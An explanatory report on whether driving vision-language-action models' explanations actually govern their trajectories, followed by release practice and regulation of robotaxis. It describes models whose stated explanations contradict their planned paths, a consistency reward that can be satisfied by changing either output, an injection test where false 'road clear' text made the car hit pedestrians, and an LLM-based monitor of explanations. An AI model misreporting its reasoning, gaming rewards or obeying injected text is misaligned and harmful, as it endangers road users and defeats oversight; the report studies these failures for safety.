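In seven of 100 cases, the model gave a sound explanation and then planned something different and dangerous. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so the model may do this more or less often in ordinary driving.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) report a much higher rate of disagreement. They took explanations that specified a move to the left or right and checked which side the trajectory ended on. Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory matched the stated direction in only 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. For AutoVLA, another driving model, the two matched in 187 of 202.

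The Alpamayo figure may exaggerate the problem, because it depends on where the trajectory ends and not on the car's position in the lane. In one case from Yu and colleagues, the model's stated plan was to nudge left around a rubbish bin. The trajectory ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's initial heading because the road curved right, but the car moved 1.5 m to the left relative to the lane, as stated.

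A model's general understanding of a scene is also a poor guide to its driving. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models which objects were affecting the car's behaviour and what would happen if the scene changed. Across the models, the correlation between correct answers and trajectory error was −0.1, or practically none, but with only 13 models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5.

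### Editing the explanation

A driving model's explanation can agree with its trajectory without influencing it. Researchers can test for influence by replacing the explanation while keeping the images the same, which is a form of fault injection.

Manalu and colleagues tested four models by deleting the explanation, reversing its decision (for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right"), or inserting a decision from another scene. They subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase, since any change of wording can move the trajectory slightly. The table gives the remaining change in trajectory as a percentage of the change caused by blanking the cameras. The ORION results come from a different set of recordings.

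| Model | Explanation deleted | Decision reversed | Decision from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.2% | 19% | 14% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 2% |
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 4% |
| ORION | 7% | −1% | 1% |

AutoVLA and ORION depended more on having some text than on what it meant, and only Alpamayo 1.5 responded consistently to the meaning. AutoVLA still followed its stated direction most often, so agreement between a model's text and its driving does not show that the meaning of the text influenced the driving.

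The researchers also edited the images to remove an object that a model had named as the reason for its decision. The new explanations no longer mentioned the object, which suggests that the explanations described what was in the images. But the new trajectories did not always match the new explanations.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber's AV Labs, ran similar tests in a driving simulator and concluded that Alpamayo 1.5's explanations strongly influence its driving. On an empty road, inserting text about a car ahead shortened the distance the model planned to cover in the next two seconds by 0.39 m. When the researchers kept inserting the text as the simulated car drove, the changes added up, and after 5.9 seconds the car was 20.1 m behind where it would otherwise have been.

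Manalu and colleagues call the link weak and Nguyen and colleagues call it strong, but much of the disagreement comes from what they compare it with. Reversing the decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory by 2.1 m on average. That is small compared with the effect of blinding the cameras and far less than the difference between stopping and driving on, but it is about the distance needed to reverse a one-metre nudge. The settings also differed. NVIDIA trained the model on real images, and the artificial images in Nguyen and colleagues' simulator probably made it rely more on text, so they treat the size of their effects as an upper limit.

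Another experiment tested whether false text could make the car ignore a real obstacle. The researchers inserted a false instruction saying the road was clear and the car should accelerate, and ran each scene four times. Without the false text, the car always stopped.

| Obstacle | Collisions with the false text |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian in the middle of the lane | 3 of 4 |
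| Stopped car in the lane | 0 of 4 |

A strong link between explanation and trajectory is therefore also dangerous, because a false statement in the explanation can override what the cameras show. Mistakes in text that the trajectory ignores do no harm, although such text is useless as an explanation. The danger is a practical concern, since a third of the explanations Yu and colleagues examined were unreliable.

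### Why a matching explanation is weak evidence

An explanation and a trajectory can match because both respond to the same images. Nguyen and colleagues found that the driving model ORION's stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed agreed with its driving 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scene. They then took an explanation that had accompanied braking and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. This shortened the planned distance over three seconds by 0.44 m on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 m, and the word "depicts" repeated shortened it by 0.85 m, so the effect did not depend on the text's meaning.

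Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, had lower agreement between its explanations and its driving, but the meaning of its text did matter. Agreement fell to 13% as it approached a stopped car, mostly because it was already moving very slowly while its explanations still called for slowing down.

Training also encourages these models to give explanations after the fact. For Alpamayo-R1, human annotators and language models wrote the example explanations. They could cite only causes visible in the two seconds before a decision, but they used the next six seconds of video to identify the decision. The driving model thus learned to imitate explanations written with knowledge of what the car had done.

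NVIDIA acknowledges that imitation alone can produce explanations that contradict the trajectory. It therefore added reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own outputs and receives rewards for good ones. One reward is 1 if the explanation and trajectory describe the same manoeuvre and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA reports that this stage improved consistency by 37%. But the model can earn this reward by changing either the explanation or the trajectory to match the other.

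Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) formalize this objection in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* They prove that an explanation must be consistent with the action if it determines the action, but that consistency does not show that it did, because the model may compute the action by a route that bypasses the explanation. They also compared 200 outputs from Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning, and found that the trajectories often improved even when the explanations stayed the same or got worse.

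Reinforcement learning may still have strengthened the link. According to Manalu and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning but the public version of Alpamayo-R1 was not. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, inserted text had three to five times as much effect on Alpamayo 1.5 as on the public R1. But Alpamayo 1.5 also has a better language model and more training data, so reinforcement learning may not account for all the difference.

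A sudden change in a driving model's explanation can be a useful warning sign, even if the explanation does not cause the trajectory. *Lost in Fog* (2026) disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor data in eight ways and compared the model's outputs with those from clean data. The trajectory moved by 21.82 m on average when the explanation changed and by 4.13 m when the explanation stayed the same. This does not show that the explanation caused the trajectory to change, because a severe disturbance could have changed both independently.

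### Reading hazards from internal activity

Researchers can also examine the network's internal values instead of its text. They train a linear probe, a formula that uses a weighted sum of these values to predict something, such as another vehicle's future position. If the probe predicts accurately on new data, the information is present in the network, though the network may not use it.

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used probes on three driving models that receive the positions of nearby vehicles, not camera images. The probes predicted which square of an 8 × 8 grid another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. The researchers examined collisions in two of the models and found that the vehicle the car was about to hit stood out clearly only in the last second. At 15 m/s, a car covers 15 m in one second but needs about 19 m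 to stop when braking at 6 m/s². Because the researchers selected collisions, the result does not show how often the models detect a danger late but still avoid a collision.

Next, the researchers edited the models' internal values so that a probe would read a different future position for the other vehicle, such as one in the car's own path. The car's plan, as read by a second probe, changed in 36 of 59, 37 of 58 and 40 of 64 cases for the three models. The models therefore often use their internal predictions, but more than a third of the edits had no effect on the plan. Some of the unchanged plans may have been acceptable anyway, and the researchers read the plans from inside the network without driving the car along them.

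Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, provide more direct evidence that a model can contain warning signs it does not act on. They trained a probe to predict failures in the next two seconds from the internal values of existing end-to-end models. Given one moment before a failure and one ordinary moment, the probe gave the first a higher risk score 83% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that checks whether successive plans agree. The probe may partly be recognizing difficult scenes, in which any driver would be more likely to fail, but the models' internal values still contained information about the risk, and their trajectories led to failures anyway.

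### Driving on recorded data and in a closed loop

Most of these models are first tested on recorded drives. In open-loop evaluation, the model receives what a human driver saw and plans a trajectory, but never controls the car. Its score is usually the average distance between its trajectory and the human's. In closed-loop evaluation, the car follows the model's plan in a simulator or on the road, and the model must then plan from the resulting situation.

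The average distance does not distinguish safe errors from dangerous ones. Suppose a human driver passed a parked car with 30 cm to spare. A plan that leaves 60 cm more room has an error of 60 cm, while a plan that leaves 40 cm less has an error of only 40 cm but hits the car.

Small errors can also accumulate. If a model drifts sideways by 10 cm every second, its average error over a six-second recording is only 30 cm, and the next recording starts from the human's correct position. In a closed loop, nothing resets the car's position, so it is 2 m off course after 20 seconds.

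Models can also do well on recorded data by taking shortcuts, because most driving is uneventful and continuing as before is usually a good prediction. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that some models planned well on recorded data without camera images or explanations, but got worse without the background information supplied as text. When the researchers falsified that information, GPT-4o still described the scene correctly, but its trajectory followed the false text. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) concludes that the usual open-loop scores cannot show whether a model's reasoning matters.

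In NVIDIA's tests, adding explanations to Alpamayo-R1 cut its trajectory error by up to 12% on difficult recorded scenes. In closed-loop simulation, the car left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters with other road users. The simulation results are encouraging, but they come from 75 scenarios, where a drop from four close encounters to three would be a 25% reduction. The other road users also followed their recorded paths and did not react to the car. NVIDIA excluded events in which the car had strayed more than 4 m from the recorded route, because the simulated images become less realistic there. This could leave out some of the worst failures.

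The difficulty of a closed-loop test depends on its scenes. *Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation* (2026) added dangerously moving pedestrians to simulated scenes, and the average driving score of seven end-to-end models fell from 88.8 to 47.4. The models stayed on the road almost as well as before but collided more often and completed much less of their routes.

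Jeon and colleagues removed the surrounding vehicles from their scenes, which should not make driving harder, but their models left the road more often. This metamorphic test, like those that Zhou and Sun ran on Apollo, showed that the models depended on other traffic, a fault that good average scores had hidden. Training on more data reduced the problem.

### Keeping something that engineers can check

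Some designs combine a learned model with parts that engineers can inspect. Liang and colleagues probed models that keep separate internal representations of other road users, the car itself and the map, so they could look for danger in each. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) describes DriveVLM-Dual, which runs a vision-language model alongside a conventional driving system. The paper also notes that free-form explanations are easy to read but hard to turn into rules a program can check.

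Yu and colleagues attempt such a check with a monitor that compares each explanation with the planned trajectory. Their best version uses a detailed road map to work out how the car would move relative to its lane, and a language model judges whether that movement matches the explanation. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, it detected 21 of the 26 mismatches, including all seven unsafe ones. It also raised an alarm for 18 of the 91 safe trajectories. The driving model produces ten plans a second, so at that rate the monitor would raise about two false alarms every second. False alarms should be less frequent in ordinary driving, but a car could not brake for each one.

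A consistency check also cannot detect a dangerous plan that matches its explanation. Five of the 15 unsafe plans that Yu and colleagues collected from unusually hazardous scenes matched their explanations.

When a driving model describes a hazard but does not act on it, the car needs a check that does not depend on the model's explanation. *Commit2Drive* (2026) observes that most current methods measure consistency or encourage it in training, while guarantees still come mainly from rule-based programs outside the model. In Or's proposal, a separate program would decide whether to allow, change or block each action before the vehicle carries it out. The program would check whether the action is physically safe and whether the sensor data is reliable enough to justify it, but would not take into account how confident the model is. A separate safety layer like the one in Synergistic Simplex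 could do part of this job, within the limits of what it can detect.

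## Road miles, staged release and approval rules

Robotaxi companies often cite the number of miles their cars have driven as evidence that their software is ready for public roads. Mileage is good evidence about common faults, but ruling out a rare one takes an enormous number of miles.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a fault causes a failure in a fraction p of all manoeuvres, independently each time. The chance that n manoeuvres in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on p, at 95% confidence, is the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

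(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. After 1,000 clean pullovers, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 333.

If the four conditions behind Waymo's pole crash coincided once in 6.25 million pullovers, engineers would need three times that many pullovers without a crash, or 18.75 million, to show that the failure was at least that rare. A fleet that makes 10,000 pullovers a day would need more than five years. A fault with exactly that rate would also have a 95% chance of causing at least one crash in that time. After one crash in n pullovers, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, and the fleet would need nearly 30 million pullovers in total.

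The death rate is even harder to bound. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the EU, suggests an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. Showing this from road data alone would take 30 million hours without a death. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) reports that the company had driven over 10 million driverless miles by February 2024. At an assumed average of 20 mph, that is 500,000 hours, so even a record with no deaths would have been consistent with a rate 60 times the target. In October 2025 the fleet was driving two million miles a week. At that pace, 30 million hours would take nearly six years.

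The formula also assumes that future driving resembles past driving. A million pullovers on wide streets are weak evidence about an alley.

### Why new software weakens old evidence

Strictly, n counts only manoeuvres by the software now in the car. If a company with 10,000 pullovers a day installs a new release every six weeks, each release performs 420,000 pullovers. If none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 140,000, which is 45 times higher than 1 in 6.25 million.

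Discarding all earlier evidence with each release is too strict, since most of the code may be unchanged. But unchanged code can behave differently when its inputs change, as it did in Waymo's school-bus release. A developer therefore has to show that a component still receives the kind of input it handled before in order to reuse old evidence about it. This is difficult for an end-to-end model, because retraining can alter the whole network at once.

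A new place can weaken the evidence in the same way without any change to the software, as ispace's change of landing site did.

### How developers decide that software is ready

Waymo has described its release criteria in several publications. *Sharing our safety framework* (2020) lists hazard analysis, scenario tests in simulation and on closed courses, and simulated deployments, which estimate the software's aggregate performance over many miles. *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) calls the safety decision dynamic and iterative, so a single approval is not final.

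Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) sets out twelve criteria for judging whether the remaining risk is acceptably low. The accompanying paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, by Waymo's Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), describes the readiness decision as an assessment of the residual risk of a new deployment. Using several criteria makes sense because a release with a good predicted crash rate could still break a particular traffic rule. But Waymo notes that the industry has no consensus on how to make this decision, so two companies can mean different things when they call a release "ready".

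*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the framework behind the release of BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. BMW had an easier problem because the system works only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h. This excludes alleys, school buses and pullovers beside utility poles, so far fewer conditions could combine to activate a fault.

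### From a code change to the whole fleet

A cautious release goes through roughly five steps, although companies combine and order them differently.

Regression tests come first, and can include a scenario for every past incident. They catch old faults that return and changes that break something the software used to do correctly. They miss faults whose triggering conditions aren't in any scenario, and faults that cause trouble only after the test ends. A scenario can also be too specific. If engineers add a scenario with a towed pickup truck after a crash with one, the software may pass that test and still mispredict a boat trailer.

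Next, engineers re-run recorded drives, feeding old sensor data to the new version and comparing its output with the previous version's. Uber ATG did this with the data from the Tempe crash. Engineers can reuse recordings to test each release on millions of miles within days, which replaces some of the evidence lost when the software changes. They can also compare internal values, which can reveal masked faults. For example, they can see that a pole's damage score has dropped from 0.9 to 0.05 even when the car was never going to hit the pole.

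However, the comparison cannot reveal a fault that both versions share. If every earlier release had given that pole 0.05, the comparison would flag nothing. Recordings also contain only situations the fleet has already met. Once the new version brakes where the old one did not, the rest of the recording no longer matches the new version's drive, and a simulator has to replace it. Drives that engineers have used to tune the software are also weaker evidence, since the software may do well on them but not elsewhere.

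The new version can then run in a real car without controlling it, which engineers call shadow mode. It receives live sensor data and plans a path while the current software or a person drives. This can expose delays and dropped data on the car's computer that a replay in a data centre would miss, and it tests the new version in situations that are not in the recordings. The log records disagreements, such as when the new version plans to drive off while the car is waiting for a school bus.

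Somebody still has to find the fault in the shadow-mode records. Suppose the two versions disagree noticeably once a mile, and one disagreement in 1.2 million is dangerous. A shadow fleet that drives 100,000 miles a day then records one dangerous disagreement every 12 days, among more than a million harmless ones. Shadow mode also cannot show what would have happened next, because other drivers react to the car's actual movements and not to the shadow version's plan. It can miss a slow drift across the lane, as open-loop evaluation can.

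Releasing new software to a few cars first reveals frequent faults, including those that depend on how other road users respond, and limits how many cars can do harm. But it usually misses rare faults. If 2% of a fleet that drives two million miles a week gets the new release, those cars cover 80,000 miles in two weeks. A fault that appears once in 1.2 million miles, the rate of Waymo's school-bus citations, has about a 6% chance of appearing in that time, compared with 96% if the whole fleet gets the release.

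The school-bus fault fits this pattern. Any cars that ran the August release in the weeks before its wide deployment did not reveal the fault. Waymo installed the correction in increments, according to the recall report that NHTSA published. This is sensible because a hurried correction can contain its own fault.

The last step is to monitor the release and, if necessary, roll back to the previous one. Monitoring helps sooner when a fault appears often and people understand it quickly. In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a Waymo car hit a pickup that was being towed backwards at an angle across two lanes. Waymo says its software mispredicted the pickup's motion because the pickup and tow truck were facing different ways. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt, but the second collision shows that cars running the same software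 can repeat a mistake before anyone has diagnosed it. Waymo began installing a correction nine days later and finished on 12 January.

Near misses can provide an earlier warning because they are more common than crashes. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarizes a European Commission study of a driving dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Comparing the distance to the vehicle ahead in one crash and one stretch of normal driving identified the crash about 88% of the time. Developers also need rule checks, as they do in simulation, but neither near-miss measures nor rule checks detect a fault while something else masks it.

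Rolling back to the previous release is faster than writing a fix, but it helps only if that release did not have the fault. It can also bring back faults that the new release had fixed. If earlier releases also have the fault, the quickest remedy is to keep the cars away from the conditions that activate it, as Waymo did with flooded roads and freeways.

### Standards and safety cases

Regulators increasingly ask developers for a safety case, a document listing claims about a vehicle's safety with the argument and evidence for each. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover.

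*Risk Management Core* (2023) states that developers must define risk acceptance criteria, which specify how much remaining risk is tolerable. It derives this requirement from ISO 21448, the standard on functional insufficiencies, and an older industrial standard. Neither UL 4600 nor ISO 21448 is binding by itself, but a law can refer to a standard. For example, the EU regulation requires assessors of driverless vehicles to be competent in ISO 26262 and an early version of ISO 21448.

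### The EU: approval before sale

In the EU, an authority must approve each type of driverless vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. A 2022 regulation covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and those that park themselves. Several of the duties it imposes concern internal faults.

| Duty | What the European Commission's regulation requires | How a latent fault could still get through |
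|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Work from hazards to the design and from the design to hazards, including wrong understanding of the surroundings and wrong decisions | Nobody thinks of the hazard |
| Scenario coverage | Cover normal, critical and failure scenarios, including foreseeable values not yet seen in data | The fault needs an unlisted combination of ordinary conditions |
| Simulated faults | Check how the vehicle responds to a fault in any individual unit | The fault does harm only together with another |
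| Independent testing | The authority runs or witnesses track and road tests and chooses the parameters | The tests are too few to meet a rare condition |
| Audit | Hold a certificate for the company's safety management, valid for up to three years | A well-run process overlooks the fault |
| Incident reporting | Report safety-relevant occurrences to the authorities | The fault stays masked and causes none |

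Two of the track tests come close to checking damage scores. In one, the car must avoid objects it cannot drive over, such as a dustbin or a fallen bicycle. In the other, it must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something harmless, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. A car that treated all objects alike would fail one of these tests, but a car that gave too low a damage score only to certain poles would probably pass both unless the testers happened to choose such a pole.

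In urban and rural driving, the regulation's minimum requirement is that a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. Elaine Herzberg's case falls just outside both limits, because she crossed at about 6 km/h in front of a car that had been travelling at 72 km/h. The manufacturer must also derive further scenarios for the conditions in which its vehicle will drive, and the regulation's examples include pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. An analyst who followed those examples would have had to consider the jaywalkers that ATG's design left out.

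The system must also "self-diagnose faults and failures". Like other health checks, this would not catch a wrong score for a pole.

The EU also restricts how many vehicles a manufacturer can register, which limits how far a fault can spread. Its small-series scheme allows at most 1,500 vehicles of one type a year, about a third of the number in Waymo's November 2026 recall over closed freeway lanes. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards lifting this limit, starting with automated valet parking. It limits such vehicles to 30 km/h and requires them to avoid colliding with anything in their path.

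### The draft UN regulation and the UK

The United Nations has prepared two sets of rules with broadly similar content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is also suitable for countries that do not, such as the United States.

Regulation 185 was not yet law in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. It will count as adopted and enter into force unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object within six months, by the end of January 2027. The global regulation does not automatically change national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to begin adopting some or all of it, but can decline if it gives written reasons.

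UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers would need an audited safety management system covering the vehicle's whole life, and would have to show that their tests, including simulations, are credible. They would also have to submit a safety case and monitor their vehicles after release. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the vehicles would have to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

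The drafts rely more on these duties than on fixed tests with pass marks, as Japan's representative explained in a session report on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This can help find internal faults, because a developer could tune a car to pass a fixed test, while a good assessor can ask what happens when a classification changes or a map is wrong. However, the result then depends heavily on whether the assessor thinks to ask such questions.

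Countries were still working out the details in October 2026, in papers that GlobalAutoRegs summarizes. A British paper points out that Regulation 185 has no specific provisions for assessing some of its requirements. Japan proposes to consider whether end-to-end models need their own requirements, because it is hard to see how they reach decisions or to trace the cause of an accident. The Netherlands suggests regulating AI through the developer's processes, partly to avoid reapproving every model update. That would save a lot of work but rely on the developer to notice when an update makes earlier evidence obsolete.

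The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for the authorization of self-driving vehicles, with the aim that they be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent further harm, not to assign blame. As of 2025, the government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

### The United States: recalls after the fact

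US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency has to approve an automated driving system's competence before the system goes on the road. After the Tempe crash, NTSB (2019) recommended that NHTSA require safety self-assessments from companies testing on public roads and evaluate whether their safeguards were adequate. It also urged Arizona to have experts review each application before granting a test permit.

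NHTSA's guidance on automated driving is still voluntary. The agency began updating it in July 2026 and is taking comments until July 2027 on topics that include safety cases, safety management and construction zones. Federal rules require companies to report certain incidents. In 2026, NHTSA sought to renew these requirements for three years, streamlining them and focusing them more on safety-critical information. But a car that passed a loading school bus without hitting anyone would not appear in crash reports.

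States fill part of the gap in different ways. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) describes a series of permits in California, a state authorization for driverless vehicles in Texas, and self-certification with detailed guidelines in Pennsylvania. A permit lets a state act without waiting for a recall. Waymo reported to another state agency that California's Department of Motor Vehicles had approved an amended operating area for the company in November 2025. A year later, the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

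Recalls usually come too late to control a software release. Waymo filed its recall over the towed pickup about a month after the last car received the fix, and its recall over school buses about three weeks after that fix was complete. Both reports publicly disclosed faults that Waymo believed it had already fixed.

### Safer on average

The argument for learning from limited deployment is that waiting can cause harm. Suppose human drivers have three injury crashes per million miles and a robotaxi fleet has one. If the fleet replaces 100 million miles of human driving a year, it prevents 200 injury crashes. A company that kept its cars off the road for a year to search for latent faults would not prevent those crashes, and might not find the faults. Driving on public roads would probably reveal some of them within weeks. Waymo made the first part of this argument in its 2024 recall announcement,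 which cites research showing that its cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities.

The comparison is a good reason to let such a fleet operate, but a low average crash rate does not limit the rate of a specific fault. Suppose a car wrongly passes a school bus once every 1.2 million miles and hits a child in 1 of 100 such events. That adds one injury crash per 120 million miles, which raises the fleet's rate by less than 1%. Even with a precisely known baseline, the company would need about 58,000 injury crashes, or 58 billion miles, to detect that increase from the crash rate alone. During that time, the fleet could be three times as safe as human drivers and still expose children near school buses to a risk that a software correction could remove.

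The average also combines old and new software. A company with an excellent record over 100 million miles can install a dangerous release tomorrow, and the average will hardly change for weeks.

Limited deployment works as a way of learning if the first failures are mild and the company corrects the fault before it causes a serious one. The pole crash in Phoenix was mild, but ATG's assumptions about pedestrians led to a serious failure. A company can improve its chances by starting at low speeds in restricted areas. It can also hold back one risky release or close one type of road and still keep most of the benefit of a safe fleet.

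EU law requires the manufacturer to show that the vehicle does not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds it unclear how developers can address anything beyond net accident statistics in practice, because the EU and UN rules it examines do not define safety clearly enough. The requirement for each scenario still directly addresses the problem with averages. But it covers only scenarios that somebody has identified, so it would have covered the approach to a pole in an alley with a missing map edge only if somebody had identified that scenario.
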